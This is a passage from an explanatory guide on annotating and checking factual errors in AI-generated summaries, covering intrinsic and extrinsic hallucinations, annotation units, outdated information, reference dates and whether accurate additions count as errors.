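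As a safeguard, Ferracane and colleagues asked annotators to attach the source sentences that showed a contradiction. Annotators can't attach evidence that something is absent, but they can search the source for the key name or number, and for a likely synonym, before marking it as missing. Maynez and colleagues also firmly told annotators not to let a summary's quality influence their judgement, a useful precaution because a clumsy sentence may be fully supported.

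### Choosing the unit

Annotators can mark single words, spans, entities (names, dates and quantities), sentences or whole summaries. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) brought together nine annotated datasets of news summaries. Annotators marked spans in three of the datasets, sentences in two, whole summaries in two, entities in one and words in one.

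The choice affects both the number of errors and their labels. Suppose a summary of the Norvale article consists of this sentence: "Mayor Tom Reed proposed closing the library, which opened in 1950." Under either definition, Reed's title is an intrinsic error and the date is an extrinsic one.

| Unit | What the annotator labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Mayor" and "1950" | One intrinsic error, one extrinsic error |
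| Span | "Mayor Tom Reed" and "which opened in 1950" | One intrinsic error, one extrinsic error |
| Entity | "Tom Reed" and "1950" | One extrinsic error; the wrong title escapes unless it counts as part of the name |
| Sentence | The whole sentence | One faulty sentence, which could receive either label |
| Summary | The whole summary | One faulty summary, which could receive either label |

Ramprasad and colleagues labelled whole sentences. This saves time, which matters when the annotators are doctors and lawyers, and it avoids arguments over where an error begins and ends. But one category then has to describe everything wrong with the sentence. One annotator might notice the title first and choose "intrinsic", while another notices the date first and chooses "extrinsic", though both have read the sentence correctly.

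Marking spans keeps the two errors apart, but the boundaries are often inconsistent. According to *Enoki* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, annotators often mark a phrase that contains the error and not just the unsupported words. Huang and Lane found that some of the datasets they combined tended to have minimal spans and others broader ones. Their detector's spans overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans, but the boundaries often differed. Its spans were on average 23 words longer than the human ones when it marked too much, and 31 words shorter when it marked too little. A word-by-word comparison counts much of this as disagreement, even if the person and the detector marked the same mistake.

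It is particularly hard to decide which words to mark as an intrinsic error. In "Mayor Tom Reed", every word comes from the article but the combination is wrong, so an annotator could reasonably mark "Mayor", "Tom Reed" or the whole phrase. In "which opened in 1950", by contrast, the date is clearly the wrong part.

Goyal and Durrett used dependency arcs, the grammatical links between pairs of words, which suit such cases. The link between "Mayor" and "Reed" is wrong, but the link between "Reed" and "proposed" is right. However, they derived these judgements from marked spans by rejecting every link that touched a marked word. If the annotator marks all of "Mayor Tom Reed", the correct link to "proposed" is rejected too.

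Minimal spans are probably the best choice for most new studies. Researchers can convert spans into sentence or summary labels later, as Huang and Lane did when they scored detectors on sentences, but they can't recover spans from sentence labels. They should tell annotators whether to include titles, prepositions and whole clauses in a span. If the budget only covers sentence labels, annotators should at least be able to choose more than one error type per sentence.

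### Assigning the label

The category options in Ramprasad and colleagues' second round come close to defining errors by origin, and they leave the label for the "9 to 2" vote just as ambiguous as that definition does. Two careful annotators could therefore follow the same instructions and label it differently.

The procedure below avoids this by recording contradiction and origin separately. It starts from content that an annotator has already marked as unsupported.

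1. Restate the marked content as one short claim. If it contains two errors, split it into two claims.
2. Find the smallest change that would bring the claim into line with the source. The words to replace or delete are the wrong terms.
3. Decide whether the source contradicts the claim, reading it in the ordinary way and assuming that both texts describe the same event. Record yes or no, and note the sentence that settles it.
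4. Decide whether the wrong terms, or a paraphrase of them, appear in the source. Record yes or no.
5. For a definition by contradiction, use the answer to step 3: yes means intrinsic and no means extrinsic. For a definition by origin, use the answer to step 4 in the same way.
6. If step 3 or step 4 has no clear answer, choose "other" and write down the reason.

Goyal and Durrett discuss an article about a legal dispute over the iPad, in which Paul Anastassiou is Apple's lawyer and Telstra runs a phone network. One summary refers to "Paul Telstra". *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a study of dialogue summaries, gives an example in which a user asks for a steak and mushroom recipe and the summary says "steak and tofu". The other two examples in the table were discussed above.

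| Summary | Does the source contradict it? | Are the wrong terms in the source? | By contradiction | By origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paul Telstra" | Yes | Yes | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "Steak and tofu" | Yes | No | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" | No | Yes | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "Their son Johnny" | No | No | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |

Step 2 prevents a common mistake. Most words in a faulty claim are usually correct, so an annotator who asks whether "a steak and tofu recipe" is in the source will find "steak" and "recipe" there and may call the error intrinsic by origin, although only "tofu" is wrong. For "Mayor Tom Reed", the label is the same whether the annotator would change the title or the name, because both are in the article.

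### Finer error types

Some researchers divide intrinsic and extrinsic errors further. Tang and colleagues surveyed earlier schemes and found that most of their error types fitted into a grid of four. An error is intrinsic or extrinsic, and it affects either a noun phrase (a subject, an object or the object of a preposition) or the predicate (the main verb and closely related words, such as adverbs). In Norvale terms, the grid looks like this:

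| | Noun phrase | Predicate |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | "**Mayor** Tom Reed proposed the closure." | "The mayor **proposed** the closure." |
| **Extrinsic** | "The library opened in **1950**." | "The council voted to **demolish** the library." |

One of their examples of an extrinsic noun-phrase error is a summary in which a "magnitude-7.5 earthquake" halts shale gas drilling in Lancashire. For an intrinsic predicate error, they give a summary saying that a Conservative MP "has resigned from his constituency". They added two more classes for sentences that are entirely wrong, one intrinsic and one extrinsic.

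An error's column in the grid can depend on how the annotator corrects it. "The mayor proposed the closure" contains a predicate error if the annotator changes "proposed" to "opposed", but a noun-phrase error if the annotator changes "the mayor" to "Tom Reed".

How much text an annotator marks can also determine the class of an error. When Tang and colleagues converted Maynez and colleagues' annotations to the grid, they counted every span that contained a predicate as a predicate error. The same error would therefore count as a noun-phrase error if an annotator marked only "1950", but as a predicate error if they marked "which opened in 1950".

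Goyal and Durrett use similar classes with a separate one for names and figures:

- **Entity errors** concern names, quantities and dates. "Paul Telstra" is intrinsic because it merges two names from the article.
- **Event errors** concern who did what. A summary that says Apple's lawyer "held a press conference" is extrinsic, because the article reports no such event. If a summary says the lawyer never claimed something, when the article says that Apple never claimed it, the error is intrinsic.
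- **Noun-phrase errors** cover other descriptions, such as an invented adjective (extrinsic) or one that belongs to something else in the article (intrinsic).
- **Other errors** include ungrammatical or repeated text and badly garbled passages. Goyal and Durrett do not divide these into intrinsic and extrinsic.

They chose grammatical classes because they wanted to improve training data and models. They describe the scheme in *Truth or Error?* (Lux, Sappelli and Larson, 2020) as aimed instead at the effect on the reader. Lux and colleagues classify each error by how the model changed the wording of the source and by what went wrong with the meaning.

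Converting labels from one scheme to another after annotation works badly. Tang and colleagues tried it with the FRANK dataset, which has one class for wrong entities and another for information from outside the article. They first treated all the wrong entities as extrinsic noun-phrase errors, then inspected them and found that some were intrinsic. FRANK covers the same XSum summaries as Maynez and colleagues' annotations, yet the converted datasets showed very different mixtures of errors. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to the conversion and partly to researchers drawing the boundaries between error types differently.

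Grammatical classes fit the errors in newer summaries less well. Ferracane and colleagues found that errors by large language models often involve an inference that does not correspond to any one part of speech, so they classified errors by the kind of mistake. Their classes include circumstantial inference, faulty logic, added world knowledge, confusion over who said or did something, and figurative language that the model took literally. In one dialogue, Alyssa jokes that the best part of the singer Fergie's national anthem is "that she acts like she nailed it". The summary says that Alyssa likes the performance. This is an intrinsic error under both definitions if the annotator recognizes the sarcasm, but a reader would learn little about what went wrong from the label "predicate error".

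Long lists of error classes have their own drawback, because the classes can overlap. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten classes for summaries of financial texts, including "causal fabrication", "unsupported inference" and "detail fabrication". An invented cause could plausibly fit any of these three. Ramnath and colleagues make the same complaint about an earlier scheme for dialogue, in which a sentence with a wrong name or tense could also count as a "contradiction".

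A finer class is therefore most useful as an extra label for people who plan to repair a particular model. It shouldn't replace the intrinsic or extrinsic label, because later researchers may be unable to reconstruct that label.

### Cases that fit neither label

Ramprasad and colleagues labelled an error "mixed" when annotators disagreed about its type. When they reviewed these errors, they found that some both misrepresented the source and added new information. Mixed errors were more common in summaries of news than of bills or medical articles.

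Mixed errors can arise in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy:

- The sentence may contain two errors, as in "Mayor Tom Reed proposed closing the library, which opened in 1950". Smaller units solve this.
- A single error may be intrinsic under one definition and extrinsic under the other, as with "9 to 2". Smaller units don't help here, but a fixed definition does.
- One of the annotators may have missed a passage in the source. A third person can settle this by looking at the evidence.

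The "mixed" label comes from comparing annotators' labels, so no annotator can choose it. Some studies let annotators choose both types. *Real-World Summarization* reuses annotations in which people labelled each summary as having no errors, a hallucination, a contradiction, or both a hallucination and a contradiction. The "both" option lets researchers distinguish one annotator seeing two problems from two annotators disagreeing about one. Ferracane and colleagues avoided mixed labels by having two linguists mark the errors but only one author, also a linguist, categorise them. This makes the labels more uniform, but it provides no check on that author's judgement.

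Annotators in Ramprasad and colleagues' study used the "other" option for vaguer problems. Their comments described sentences that contained no clear misunderstanding but were misleading overall, for instance because they generalised from something specific. They put none of the errors in Flan-T5's news summaries in this category.

"Norvale is closing its libraries" is an over-generalisation, since the article mentions only one library. An annotator can still label it. The error is extrinsic by contradiction, because the article does not rule out further closures, but intrinsic by origin, because "libraries" comes from the article's "library". Neither label describes the problem very well. Over-generalisation is also easy to miss. In Huang and Lane's analysis, it explained 14% of the detector's misses, second only to human labelling mistakes. *From Tokens to Semantics* gives it a class of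 its own, along with dropped qualifiers and merged claims. Ramnath and colleagues place exaggeration under "changed meaning".

Ramnath and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, "viewpoint distortion", in which a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. Suppose the Norvale article quoted Ruiz as saying the closure would save no money. A summary that states "The closure will save no money" adds no new terms and contradicts nothing, but it presents the mayor's opinion as the newspaper's. Ramnath and colleagues found this problem in 20.8% of 192 summaries. They left it out of their hallucination category because they consider it acceptable in casual settings, though not in, for example, a bank's record of a conversation with a client. In a study of news summaries, it would be reasonable to mark such a statement as unsupported, since the article supports only the claim that Ruiz said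 it.

Misleading emphasis is the hardest problem for this kind of protocol to catch. A summary might read, in full, "Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed the closure of the Mill Street library." The article supports every word, but a reader would not learn that the council voted for the closure and might assume that the library is safe. An annotator who follows the first-round instructions has nothing to mark, so the sentence never reaches the second round, where annotators can choose "other". The number of "other" errors therefore probably understates how many summaries mislead. To catch such summaries, an evaluator needs a separate question about the summary as a whole, such as whether someone who read only the summary would form a false belief about the main event.

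## Checking added information: factual, outdated or non-factual

An annotator who has labelled "The library opened in 1931" extrinsic still has to find out whether the date is right. Ramprasad and colleagues had their experts look for outside evidence with tools such as Google Search and Wikipedia. The form for the second round described three possible results for added information, which the researchers then converted into labels:

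| Description on the form | Label |
|---|---|
| Not in the source, but an internet search confirms that it is accurate | Extrinsic factual |
| Not in the source, but an internet search confirms that it used to be accurate and is now outdated | Extrinsic factual, outdated |
| Not in the source, and an internet search cannot verify it | Extrinsic non-factual |

They added the outdated label because the world keeps changing after a model's training data end. Their example is a country's former president. The label's name classes outdated information as "factual", so anyone who quotes a total for factual additions should check whether it includes outdated ones.

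### False claims and unverifiable claims

The paper's main text defines a non-factual error as one that is "inconsistent with world knowledge", and therefore false. The form instead uses the non-factual label for information that a search "can not" verify, which might still be true.

Suppose the Norvale council's website says the library opened in 1931. A summary that gives the year as 1950 is then false. Another summary says that Reed used the library as a child, which a web search neither confirms nor refutes. The only option on the form that could fit either statement is "non-factual", so both get that label. A high non-factual count could therefore mean that a model added many false details, or many that were too obscure to check by searching.

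Some true information will also be labelled non-factual. If nobody has put the library's history online, the annotator can't confirm "1931" by searching and has to choose the same option as for "1950". This probably affects some subjects more than others. Annotators can nearly always find out who was prime minister in a given year, but they may well fail to confirm a detail of a small drug trial. A higher non-factual share in one domain is therefore weak evidence that the models invented more there.

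Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) state the same rule openly in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries that the summariser BART generated from BBC articles. If the article did not support an entity, they looked it up online, and they counted it as non-factual if they could neither prove nor disprove it. They labelled 421 entities non-factual, about half of the extrinsic ones, but the published counts don't show how many of the 421 are false.

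At least one summary adds non-factual information. The article marks the first anniversary of a siege in Sydney, and the summary places the siege at "the Waverley cafe". A search shows that it happened at the Lindt café. The summary also says that two women died, but one of the victims, Tori Johnson, was a man. An annotator who checks only names and numbers could miss this second error, because the number of deaths is correct.

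The check also has to cover each addition separately. Maynez and colleagues had judged whether a summary as a whole was factual, and Cao and colleagues converted those judgements into labels for single entities. If a summary was non-factual, they assumed that the entities in its extrinsic spans were also non-factual, unless they appeared in the source. Under this rule, if a summary adds a correct opening date and names the wrong architect, both additions can be labelled non-factual. Cao and colleagues describe the converted data as noisy.

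### TempoSum

In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) made outdated information a separate class before Ramprasad and colleagues did. Their test collection, TempoSum, shows how summarisers handle articles that report something newer than their stored knowledge.

The researchers tested models trained on text written no later than 2019, so they looked for facts that changed afterwards. They used Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Joe Biden, position held, Vice President of the United States). In 2021 the object became "President of the United States". They chose only political offices because these change hands often and appear in much of the news.

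They then collected BBC and CNN articles that contained both the subject and the object of a changed fact and whose reference summaries contained at least one of them. This produced 2,260 BBC articles and 3,250 CNN articles from 2020 to 2022. For comparison, they collected 6,254 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 and 970 CNN articles from 2012 to 2015, the period that the models' training data cover.

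Cheang and colleagues' assumption that every later article conflicts with what the models learned is only approximately true. Their rule accepts the old office as well as the new one, so a 2021 article that only mentions Biden's years as vice president could qualify.

Four of the paper's authors annotated summaries of 150 random articles from each of the four sets, 600 in all, with two annotators for each article. They first decided whether the article entailed everything in the summary. If it did not, they checked the unsupported part in Wikipedia and chose one of three labels:

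- **Factual** if it agreed with what was known when the article came out.
- **Outdated** if it agreed only with what had been true before then.
- **Non-verifiable** if knowledge from no period supported it. Ungrammatical or meaningless summaries also went here.

The non-verifiable class therefore mixes false claims and uncheckable ones, as in the other two studies, and adds garbled text.

The main comparison was between two summarisers. PEGASUS had trained on a large amount of general text before it learned to summarise, a stage called pre-training. The other, a plain Transformer, started from nothing and learned only from the summarisation dataset. On the later articles, they produced these shares of summaries with each kind of error:

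| Articles from 2020 to 2022 | PEGASUS | Transformer without pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, outdated | 39.81% | 33.33% |
| BBC, non-verifiable | 24.07% | 67.59% |
| CNN, outdated | 3.94% | 4.72% |
| CNN, non-verifiable | 4.72% | 26.77% |

The BBC figures are thin evidence for Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that pre-training encourages a model to add outdated information. The two annotators' labels matched on 72% of the 150 later BBC articles, which is 108 articles. All the percentages the paper reports for the later articles correspond to whole numbers out of 108, not 150, so they seem to leave out every article on which the annotators disagreed. Those articles were probably the harder ones.

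On this reading, 43 PEGASUS summaries and 36 Transformer summaries contain outdated information. If we treat the two sets as independent samples, the gap of seven is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. For CNN, the percentages fit five PEGASUS summaries and six Transformer summaries out of 127.

Readers also can't add up the rates for the classes, because one summary could contain two kinds of error. The two BBC rates for PEGASUS sum to 63.88%, but only 61.11% of its summaries had any unsupported content.

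The difference between the two datasets is much larger. PEGASUS wrote outdated information roughly ten times as often when trained on XSum and run on BBC articles as when trained on CNN/DailyMail and run on CNN articles. This fits the fact that training on XSum rewards models for adding names that are not in the article. The Transformer had no pre-training but still put outdated information into a third of its BBC summaries, so it can only have learned this from XSum.

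In one example from Cheang and colleagues, a BBC article from 2020 describes the prime minister announcing a lockdown and names Boris Johnson. PEGASUS generated a summary in which "Prime Minister David Cameron" had defended the government's response to the coronavirus. Cameron was prime minister for most of the years XSum covers, and Cheang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate the title with his name.

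Cheang and colleagues also tested two methods for keeping PEGASUS closer to its source. CLIFF, which trains a model to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, lowered the outdated rate on the later BBC articles from 39.81% to 25.00%. On CNN the rate rose from 3.94% to 6.30%, which would be only three more summaries. ENT, which encourages a model to copy names from the article, raised the BBC rate to 44.44%. They suspect that ENT failed because it covers only named entities, which excludes phrases such as "the prime minister".

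### Which part of the sentence to check

David Cameron left office in 2016, so the sentence about his response to the coronavirus was never true. Cheang and colleagues still call it outdated, because they instruct annotators to check the unsupported entity rather than the whole sentence. An annotator who checked the whole sentence would find no date when it was true and label it non-verifiable. The same applies to the example in their definition of an outdated error, in which "Vice President Joe Biden" signs orders to speed up vaccinations.

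Checking only the addition is better because it separates outdated information from invented information. The annotator has to write the addition as a short claim, such as "David Cameron is prime minister", before searching. The claim depends on the summary's wording. For example, "Deputy Mayor Ana Ruiz" implies that Ruiz holds the office now, which stopped being true in January, but "Ana Ruiz, a former deputy mayor" is true.

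### The reference date

Whether added information is "outdated" depends on the reference date. Suppose a 2015 article mentions Joe Biden without a title and a summary adds "Vice President". Biden was vice president in 2015, so the addition is factual if the annotator judges it by the date of publication, but outdated if the annotator judges it by the facts of 2023.

| Added to an article from 2015 | Judged at publication | Judged in 2023 | Judged in December 2026 |
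|---|---|---|---|
| "Vice President Joe Biden" | Factual | Outdated | Outdated |
| "President Joe Biden" | Not yet true | Factual | Outdated |

TempoSum's instructions prevent the disagreement over "Vice President" by fixing the date at publication, but they have no label for "President", which was not true in 2015 or earlier but is supported by later knowledge. This gap hardly mattered for models whose knowledge was older than the articles. A current model usually has newer knowledge than the archive article it summarises, so it could easily make this mistake. Similarly, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", from Maynez and colleagues' study, was false when the model wrote it and becomes true when Khan leaves office.

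Annotators using Ramprasad and colleagues' form mark whether information "is outdated", but the form gives no date to judge against. The news articles, from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, date from 2017 or earlier, while the version of GPT-3.5 used dates from March 2023. If a summary of a 2014 article correctly added "Prime Minister" to David Cameron's name, an annotator who relied on a current search would label the title outdated. Some of the errors reported as outdated may therefore reflect the age of the articles rather than outdated knowledge in the models.

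Cao and colleagues don't discuss the date either, but one of their examples suggests they judged facts as of the article's date. An article about the 2015 refugee crisis mentions "Mr Juncker", and BART expanded this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Their 2021 paper calls the added title factual, although Juncker left the post in 2019. However, their annotators had no "outdated" label to choose, so they may never have considered which date to use.

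Another candidate is the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the cutoff and a fixed Wikidata snapshot to sort answers to questions about 1,342 facts. In its example, a team has had three coaches, A, B and then C. If the model's data end in 2024, naming A or B is an "anachronism". If they end in 2022, naming A is "stale recall", naming B is "obsolete-current", and naming someone who never held the job is "confabulation". This helps a developer distinguish a model whose training data end before C took over from one whose data should have covered the change. The cutoff is less useful as a test of truth, because a wrong title misleads readers regardless of when the training data end.

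For news summaries, the publication date is the sensible default for judging added information, because readers take the summary as a report of the article and expect its titles and figures to fit the time of the events. The date of use matters more if someone will act on the summary. For example, a summary of an old hospital letter might add that a drug is the recommended first treatment. That may have been correct when the doctor wrote the letter but dangerous by the time another doctor reads the summary. Here the evaluator should judge the addition at both dates.

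### When outdated information contradicts the source

The Norvale article calls Ana Ruiz mayor, and Ruiz was deputy mayor until January. A summary that says "Deputy Mayor Ana Ruiz" adds a term that the article does not contain, so an annotator who sorts errors by origin will label this one extrinsic and then outdated. Because the article also contradicts "Deputy Mayor", an annotator who sorts by contradiction will label the error intrinsic. Only extrinsic errors have subtypes, so that annotator will not record that the title used to be correct.

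This overlap is common. Cheang and colleagues chose articles expected to conflict with the models' stored knowledge, so most of the outdated errors they found probably contradict the article. Few of these would remain extrinsic under the definition by contradiction. An outdated error is extrinsic under that definition only if the article does not address the matter, for example if it refers to Ruiz only by name.

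Studies that use different definitions can thus report very different counts of outdated information for the same summaries. An evaluator measuring how often outdated knowledge gets into summaries needs to check claims that contradict the source as well as claims the source doesn't mention. The extra searching is usually limited to titles, records and figures that change.

Bang and colleagues do not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data, as in their example about the Tokyo Olympics. This is reasonable when someone asks a model a question without supplying a document, but it doesn't apply to an outdated title in a summary. "Deputy Mayor Ana Ruiz" contradicts the article, so it is an intrinsic hallucination in their scheme even if every document in the training data gives that title.

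### Outdated information from current models

The summarisers in TempoSum are now old. Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns chatbots that answer questions about the news. These chatbots search the web and condense what they find, which resembles summarising, except that they also choose the sources.

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They found major accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers, but this figure combines outdated information with other errors.

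The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes examples of two quite different problems. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited correctly stated that Francis had died and Leo XIV was pope. This is the same kind of error as "Deputy Mayor Ana Ruiz". Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, and it correctly cited a 2023 news story that had since gone out of date. If the story supported both statements, they are faithful, because repeating an outdated source is not an extrinsic error.

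Errors about who holds political office come up repeatedly. DW, the German international broadcaster, took part in the study and reported that an assistant named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. According to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*, ChatGPT and Copilot described Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon as still in office after both had left. Journalists ask many questions about politics, so these examples don't show that models make more errors about political offices than about, say, sports records.

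Outdated information was still a problem in autumn 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It scored timeliness separately from factuality and found that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

A model may make fewer outdated additions when the user supplies the article to summarise, because it doesn't have to find the source itself. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions about BBC stories from the same day. With web search, four of them answered more than 90% correctly. Turning search off lowered accuracy by 31–46%, but when a chatbot had found the right source, it almost always answered correctly.

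*HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the more capable models it tested and counted only 17 extrinsic errors, in which the model added an outside fact. One small model, OLMo 7B, made 11 of them. Outdated additions can make up only part of those 17, unless the annotators labelled some as misreadings of the article.

Automatic checks against the web don't distinguish outdated information from invented information. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four such checks to summaries by people and by language models, and the human summaries score higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. These scores measure how well outside evidence supports a summary's claims. Outdated and invented claims would both lower them, so the results don't show how much of the models' lower scores is due to outdated knowledge.

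Telling a model today's date may not do much to prevent outdated additions. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated which year a model treats as the present from the verb tense it prefers after phrases such as "In 1960 there". On average across 13 models, this implied year was within about ten months of the end of the training data. When the prompt stated a different year, models repeated that year in 94.6% of cases when asked, but the year implied by their verbs changed to match in only 1.7%. The experiments used fairly small open models and tested grammar rather than facts such as job titles, so they are only weak evidence about why outdated additions occur.

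### A checking procedure

The steps below begin once an annotator has marked something as unsupported. They work under either definition of an extrinsic error.

1. Write the addition as one short claim, without the rest of the sentence. Keep any words that place it in the past, such as "former" or "in 2015".
2. Write down the reference date before searching. For a news article, use the date of publication. If the source has no date, use the latest event it mentions and note that this is an estimate.
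3. Follow a list of allowed evidence that the whole team has agreed on in advance, for example official records, Wikipedia and archived news reports. Exclude pages written by a language model, and set a time limit for each claim.
4. Choose one of five results: true at the reference date, true earlier but no longer, not yet true, false, or not verifiable.
5. Choose "false" only if a piece of evidence conflicts with the claim at every date up to the present. Choose "not verifiable" only after trying everything on the list.
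6. Save the link, the relevant passage and the date of the search, so that another annotator can repeat the check.

XSum removes the opening sentence from each source article, but that sentence is still on the BBC's website. An annotator who searches for an added name may find it in that sentence. This is good evidence that the name is correct, but the annotator should still mark it as unsupported, because the sentence was not in the model's input.

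If the Norvale paper printed its article in March, the results might look like this:

| Claim added by the summary | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1931 | The council's website gives 1931 | True |
| Ana Ruiz is deputy mayor | Council minutes show that Ruiz became mayor in January | True earlier but no longer |
| The library is closed | A report from June describes its last day | Not yet true |
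| The library opened in 1950 | The council's website gives 1931 | False |
| Tom Reed used the library as a child | Nothing in any listed source | Not verifiable |

Choosing among five results takes no more searching than choosing among three, because the annotator has to look at the same evidence either way. A researcher who needs a figure closer to Ramprasad and colleagues' non-factual class can add "false" and "not verifiable" together, but splitting that class in an existing dataset would require repeating the searches.

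## Deciding whether accurate additions count as errors

After an annotator confirms that the Mill Street library opened in 1931, the evaluator still has to decide whether a summary that adds this date contains an error. Researchers disagree, and the choice affects a model's error rate and ranking.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the two possible rules formally. They studied answers to questions, but the rules also work for summaries if *R* stands for the source and *c* for a single claim in the summary. Under the faithfulness rule, a summary contains an error if the source fails to support at least one claim:

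$$\exists c:\ R \not\models c$$

Under the factual-correctness rule, it contains an error if the source contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim such as a name or date is untrue:

$$\exists c:\ (R \models \neg c)\ \lor\ (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c))$$

The source doesn't say when the library opened. "The library opened in 1931" is true, so it is an error only under the faithfulness rule, while "The library opened in 1950" is false and is an error under both rules. A true statement that contradicts the source is also an error under both.

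Valjakka and colleagues had a human annotator check 900 answers for factual correctness, then had language models label the same answers under each rule. GPT-5.4 flagged 81% of the answers by Llama-3-8B under the faithfulness rule but only 47% under the factual-correctness rule. The human annotator found errors in 45%. The gap between the two rules is probably smaller for summaries, because the reference answers in these datasets are so short that almost any elaboration goes beyond them, whereas an article supports much of what a summary might include.

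### The arguments on each side

Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary because, they argue, people naturally use background knowledge when they summarise. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience reflects what that audience needs to know. But the study's annotators checked only whether additions were true, so its figures don't show how many of the true ones would have helped a reader.

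Cao and colleagues similarly defend the title that BART added to Jean-Claude Juncker's name, because someone who sees only the summary may need the title to understand why his speech mattered. They applied this view when training a summariser, penalising names and figures that seemed false but not additions that seemed true.

Ji and colleagues agree that a true addition can make a summary more informative, but they report that most of the literature treats such additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. The strict view therefore objects to true and false additions alike. A person using the summary can't tell whether "1931" or "1950" is correct, so they have to search elsewhere or trust the model.

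Whether an accurate addition counts as an error also depends on the model's instructions. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the prompt used in that study and in FaithBench. The prompt requires the model to answer "solely by the text in the passage provided". Adding the library's opening date would break this instruction, even if the date is right. If the prompt instead asked for a summary "with any background a newcomer would need", adding the date would be part of what the user requested.

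One way to resolve the dispute is to let users decide. Ji and colleagues recommend research on controllability, meaning ways to adjust how much a model adds to its source. The user's setting would then determine what the model should do, but an evaluator would need to know that setting before counting errors.

### A news digest, a patient's notes and a contract

The case for accepting true additions is fairly strong in a news digest. Writing "the Mill Street library, which opened in 1931" gives readers some idea of what the town is losing. If the date were wrong, the harm would be small and a reader could correct it with a quick search. The exception is a digest that attributes its content to a source. "The Norvale paper reports that the library, opened in 1931, will close" misreports the paper, which never mentioned the date.

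Clinical summaries are different because a statement can be true in general but false of the patient. Suppose a hospital note lists metformin without giving a reason, and the summary reads "metformin for type 2 diabetes". An annotator can confirm online that metformin is a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, but that verifies only the general claim. Doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, and no public source can show why this patient takes it. Even if the patient does have diabetes, the next doctor may take the summary as evidence that a colleague recorded the diagnosis.

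The evaluation of *AgenticSum*, the system for summarising clinical notes, fits the strict view. Raters saw a note and two summaries of it, and had to choose the summary with more content that the note did not support, whether or not that content was true. They also scored the severity of the unsupported content in each summary from 1 to 5, which gave them some room to treat a harmless addition more leniently than a dangerous one.

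Attribution also matters in legal summaries. If a summary of a contract adds a customer's right to cancel within 14 days, the right may well exist under consumer law, but a client would assume that the contract grants it and might cite the wrong document in a dispute. However, a summary of a court judgment may be seriously misleading if it leaves out that a higher court has since overturned the decision, even though that fact can't be in the judgment itself.

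The best solution for such cases is probably to limit the summary to what the source supports and put outside information in a separate note with its own reference. The reader can then check it, which removes the main objection to true additions. Ding and colleagues similarly required their annotators to cite a reliable web page whenever they accepted a sentence based on outside knowledge.

It seems reasonable to count unmarked additions as errors in clinical and legal summaries, even if they are true. In a news digest, an evaluator can usually accept true additions unless the instructions forbid them or the summary attributes them to the source.

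### How often the additions are true

The dispute over accurate additions would matter little if models rarely made them. Published estimates of the share of additions that are accurate range from about one in ten to about one in two, mainly because researchers counted different things.

The low figure comes from Maynez and colleagues. Three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each of 1,869 summaries with unsupported content was true. The best of the four summarisers was BERTS2S, the only one with pre-training. Of its 500 summaries, 64.1% contained an extrinsic error and 6.6% contained one but were factual, so about 10% of its summaries with extrinsic errors were factual. For the other three, the share was between 3% and 7%.

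These results are easy to misquote. Maynez and colleagues write in their main text that 6.6% of the model's hallucinations were factual, but in their full results 6.6% is the share of all 500 summaries. They also call over 90% of the model's hallucinations "erroneous", which is slightly too high on their own figures. The hallucinated summaries not counted as factual also include any on which the three annotators disagreed.

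Cao and colleagues found a much higher share of factual additions. Of the 862 extrinsic entities in their BART summaries, 441 (51%) were factual. The 862 exclude another 55 entities that they classed as intrinsic errors.

The biggest difference is that Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, while Cao and colleagues judged individual entities. Under the first approach, one false detail makes a summary non-factual even if its other additions are true. For example, one summary correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 but was non-factual because it also mentioned a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Cao and colleagues' method would count one true entity and one false one in that summary.

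As a rough estimate, if each addition is true with probability *p*, independently of the others, a summary with *k* additions is entirely true with probability *p*ᵏ. For *p* = 0.51, that is 26% for two additions and 13% for three. The difference in unit could therefore explain most of the gap if summaries typically had three or more additions. But the 800 BART summaries contained only 862 extrinsic entities, so most had fewer than three, and other differences must have contributed.

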